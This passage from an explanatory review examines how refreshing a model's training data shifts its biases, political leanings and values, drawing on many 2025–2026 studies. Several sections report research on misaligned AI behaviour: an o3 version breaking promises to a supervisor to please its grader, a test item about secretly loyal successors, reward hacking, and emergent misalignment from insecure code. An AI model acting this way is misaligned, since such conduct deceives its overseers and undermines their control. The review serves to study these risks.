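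The overall score barely changed, with a standard deviation over time of 1.4 points on one test and 1.1 on the other. Scores for particular groups varied more. On the first test, the score for religious stereotypes rose from 51 to 63 in two years. On the second, the model tended to favour sentences that contradicted religious stereotypes, so it's hard to say that the model simply became more prejudiced. Some changes also cancelled out in the overall score. On the second test, the score for skin colour usually rose as the score for sexual orientation fell, and vice versa (a correlation of −0.81).

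Two years may be too short for social attitudes to change much. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) covered seven decades in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*. For each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, they trained a separate copy of each of three much larger models, including Llama 3 70B, on that decade's bestselling novels, using 593 books in all. They then had the copies complete undated sentences, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", and used GPT-4 to classify the people in the completions.

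Women held 8% of the leadership roles in completions from the 1950s models and 22% in those from the 2010s models, though the figure fell to 4% just before jumping to 12% in the 1990s. References to same-sex relationships went from 0% in the 1980s to 10% in the 2000s. Newer text didn't always make the models more tolerant. Negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% in the 2000s, probably because of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

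The changes often match the history of the period, even though the prompts did not mention a period, so training alone can change what a model writes by default. But Madhusudan and colleagues trained the models to complete passages from novels, so the experiment can't distinguish whether the models came to prefer male executives or just learned to write like a novelist of the 1950s. The samples were also small. Each copy produced 50 completions per prompt, so a rise from 4% to 12% is four more completions.

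Some values may be harder to move than others. Qiu and colleagues compared the models they had trained on successive centuries. The models' views of the world generally became less similar as the centuries grew further apart, but their scores for basic moral concerns stayed similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has changed little over history, but the lasting influence of Llama 3's modern training could also explain the similar scores.

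New text also represents some people more than others. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies showing that government control of the media affects models' output through their training data. If state media produce much of the new text about a country, updating a model with that text could teach it the government's position on recent events, whether or not citizens share it.

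### Successive versions of ChatGPT

Several studies have measured political change between released models. *“Turning right”?*, a 2025 study, used the same 62-statement test as Feng and colleagues. According to Euronews (2025), the researchers repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had moved significantly to the right over time, though both remained on the libertarian left. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 using 4,000 answers, and the newer versions appeared less left-leaning.

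*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) followed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for 36 weeks. Every week, the researchers asked the same 200 questions about politically relevant changes in regulation. The answers were mostly neutral, with a small but increasing shift to the right that often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

Greater caution may explain these results more simply than an era effect does. A model that starts on the left will appear to move right if it becomes more cautious. For example, if a model scores −6 on a scale where 0 is the centre and then halves the strength of every answer, its score rises to −3 without it adopting any right-wing positions. The increase in hedging in *Changing Tunes* fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

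A new version also differs from the old one in much more than the date of its training text. Its developer may have changed the model's size, the example conversations, the answers that training rewards, the rules on political neutrality or the system prompt. Any of these could affect political answers. *“Turning right”?* reports that the shift was not directly linked to changes in the training data, but OpenAI doesn't publish that data, so outside researchers can't easily separate its effect from that of the other changes.

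Some of Vasilyev's month-long tests show how this can mislead. Claude Opus 5 reported the same knowledge cutoff, the end of May 2026, every day, yet on five days in September its scores for presidential actions moved towards zero for all four administrations. At one of its two effort settings, it rated 8% of the actions as having no material effect, against 0.3% on the other days of that period. The change, whose cause is unknown, ended when Anthropic released the next version.

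The opposite happened with Claude Sonnet 5. On the six days when it reported a cutoff of August 2026 instead of January, its scores for past presidential actions hardly changed. It rated the hypothetical reforms as somewhat less beneficial (an average of 3.41 instead of 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5), and its comments were 16% longer. The lower ratings might be due to newer knowledge or to a different configuration of the model, and a model's report of its own cutoff isn't reliable. In these two cases, the larger change in judgment occurred without any apparent change in knowledge.

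A sound comparison would start with one base model, continue its training on newer text, and give the old and new versions identical post-training. Even then, the result would depend on how strongly post-training influences values.

### Would post-training restore the old values?

In *Value Drifts*, first released in October 2025, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models' values through post-training. They used four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular points in training, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and Bhatia and colleagues averaged these probabilities. They defined drift as the change in an average between two points in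 training.

Most of the drift happened during supervised fine-tuning, much of it early. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. It was close to its peak after 9% of the training. When they used Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

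The models had largely copied the attitudes in the examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. These collections were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values was a side effect.

The next step is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on two popular datasets had little further effect on the model's values. The answers in each pair usually differed in style or length but expressed similar values. To test whether this similarity was the reason, they built a dataset in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. The table shows how much three training methods changed the smaller Llama model's probability of supporting immigration, in percentage points.

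| Training method | Popular preference data | Opposing answers, with support marked as better |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11 | 0 |
| DPO | +2 | +53 |
| SimPO | +18 | +15 |

The contrast in the data made a large difference with DPO, but not with PPO or SimPO. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and Bhatia and colleagues found that a weaker penalty allowed more drift. SimPO has little further effect once the better answer is more likely than the other by a set margin. On some topics, the popular data also caused more drift than the "minimal" amount Bhatia and colleagues describe. SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points, not far below the 38-point change from supervised fine-tuning on immigration.

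These results suggest that if a developer updates a base model and then repeats the same supervised fine-tuning, the assistant's stances would return to roughly where they were, at least on topics the fine-tuning examples cover. The examples may also preserve old values for longer than the developer intended. The assistant's side of the WildChat conversations came largely from GPT-3.5, so a model trained on them in 2026 would still learn GPT-3.5's neutral style. Later preference training probably wouldn't correct this unless the paired responses differed clearly in values.

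However, Bhatia and colleagues didn't compare base models trained on different periods, so they didn't test whether fine-tuning removes differences that a refresh has created. There is some reason to think fine-tuning wouldn't remove them completely. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern in models after pretraining, and concluded that post-training changes this structure selectively but doesn't create it.

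The example of beating a child for lying shows how a difference could persist but be too small to detect. Suppose a refresh lowers the weight on old text from 10% to 5%, and the base model's probability of endorsing the beating falls from 12.5% to 8.75%. If the same reward training then divides the odds by 1,000, the probabilities become about 0.014% and 0.010%, and no practical test would detect the difference. If it divides the odds by only 10, the probabilities become 1.4% and 0.95%, which a large test could distinguish.

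Developers who train the finished assistant directly take a different risk, because the new training can damage what post-training achieved, even if the new data is not harmful in itself. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, and then applied the same behaviour where it was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, their rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. The researchers matched each set of training examples to a test in which the behaviour would be wrong, so an ordinary news corpus would probably do less damage. But checking each document in a refresh for objectionable content would not rule out such damage.

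Further alignment training can repair much of the damage, but not always all of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and then trained it on 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless examples. The harmful answers almost disappeared from a standard test. But when a system prompt about coding made the context resemble the insecure-code training, the model still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. By analogy, a refreshed model might express its old values in an ordinary chat but different ones when a prompt resembles the new documents, such as a request to continue a recent news article. Nobody appears to have tested this.

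### Text about AI

A refresh can change what a model learns about AI systems as well as about people. An assistant usually writes as an AI, so it learns something about the character it is playing from text about how AI systems behave. Newer corpora contain far more of this text, including reports of dangerous behaviour, product reviews and ordinary conversations with chatbots.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured the effect by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from 550 billion tokens of text, but they varied the amount and kind of text about AI. One model received ordinary web text. Another received web text with most discussion of AI removed, which affected about 9% of the main training data. Two more received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made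 up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and a choice between two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

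| Text about AI in the training data | Situations covered by the documents | Textbook situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, including about 150,000 safety examples. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with extra good examples. Post-training reduced the difference between these two models, but most of it remained.

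Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents late, as a refresh would. They trained one model on another billion tokens after its main training, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI and half repeated from earlier training. After post-training, it was only two percentage points worse than the model trained on such documents throughout, which had been given about ten times as many. A short refresh could therefore have a large effect on how an assistant expects an AI to act.

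It's less clear whether a real refresh would make a model's behaviour better or worse. The bad examples raised the base model's rate by only six points in the situations they covered. After post-training, the model that had seen them throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. But they report that some other ways of adding the bad examples produced lasting increases in misalignment, which is worrying because a refresh always comes late in training.

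Real text about AI is also more mixed than documents written for an experiment. The test used simple choices between two written options, and the models were far smaller than leading assistants. Their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning on reasoning or on tasks with checkable answers, both of which leading developers use.

### Implanted beliefs

Experiments that change one belief can show whether a model's behaviour follows new facts without being trained on new behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one on synthetic documents in which the grader, the automated system that scores the model's work, rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They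 trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

For a version from late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewards finished tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

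The large gap looks like the law example, but with a less admirable aim. A model that consistently tries to please the grader will keep or break promises depending on what it believes the grader wants, so its conduct can change from mostly dishonest to mostly honest while its aim stays the same. The comparison between versions suggests that earlier training determines how much a given fact affects a model's behaviour. A knowledge update that includes articles about how companies score their models could have little effect on one assistant and a large effect on another.

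Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt, or recognise them as a test. Facts from a prompt or search may therefore change behaviour differently from facts learned in training.

A new belief may also fail to change the associations around it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents to a model's training that described reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of it. They hoped this would keep the model from becoming more generally misaligned when later training taught it to cheat on tasks, which is a known side effect. The documents didn't prevent this, but telling the model during the later training that cheating was acceptable did. They found that synthetic documents could predictably steer what a model learned later if they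 added new associations, but had unpredictable effects if they had to override existing ones.

In the experiments on the current year, fine-tuning similarly moved OLMo2's verb tenses towards 2041 more easily than back to 1988. A refresh might therefore easily give a model an attitude to something new, such as a technology that didn't exist before the cutoff. Changing its attitude to smacking could be harder, because decades of text already link smacking with particular judgments.

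Even a successfully implanted motive can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional trading company whose dispatchers follow a fair-minded charter when they choose a crew. The models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable one. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the job training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, showing a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter. After this training, the largest model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

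In conversation, however, the two versions showed similar knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew anyway. Interviewing a refreshed model about its values could therefore fail to reveal this kind of change.
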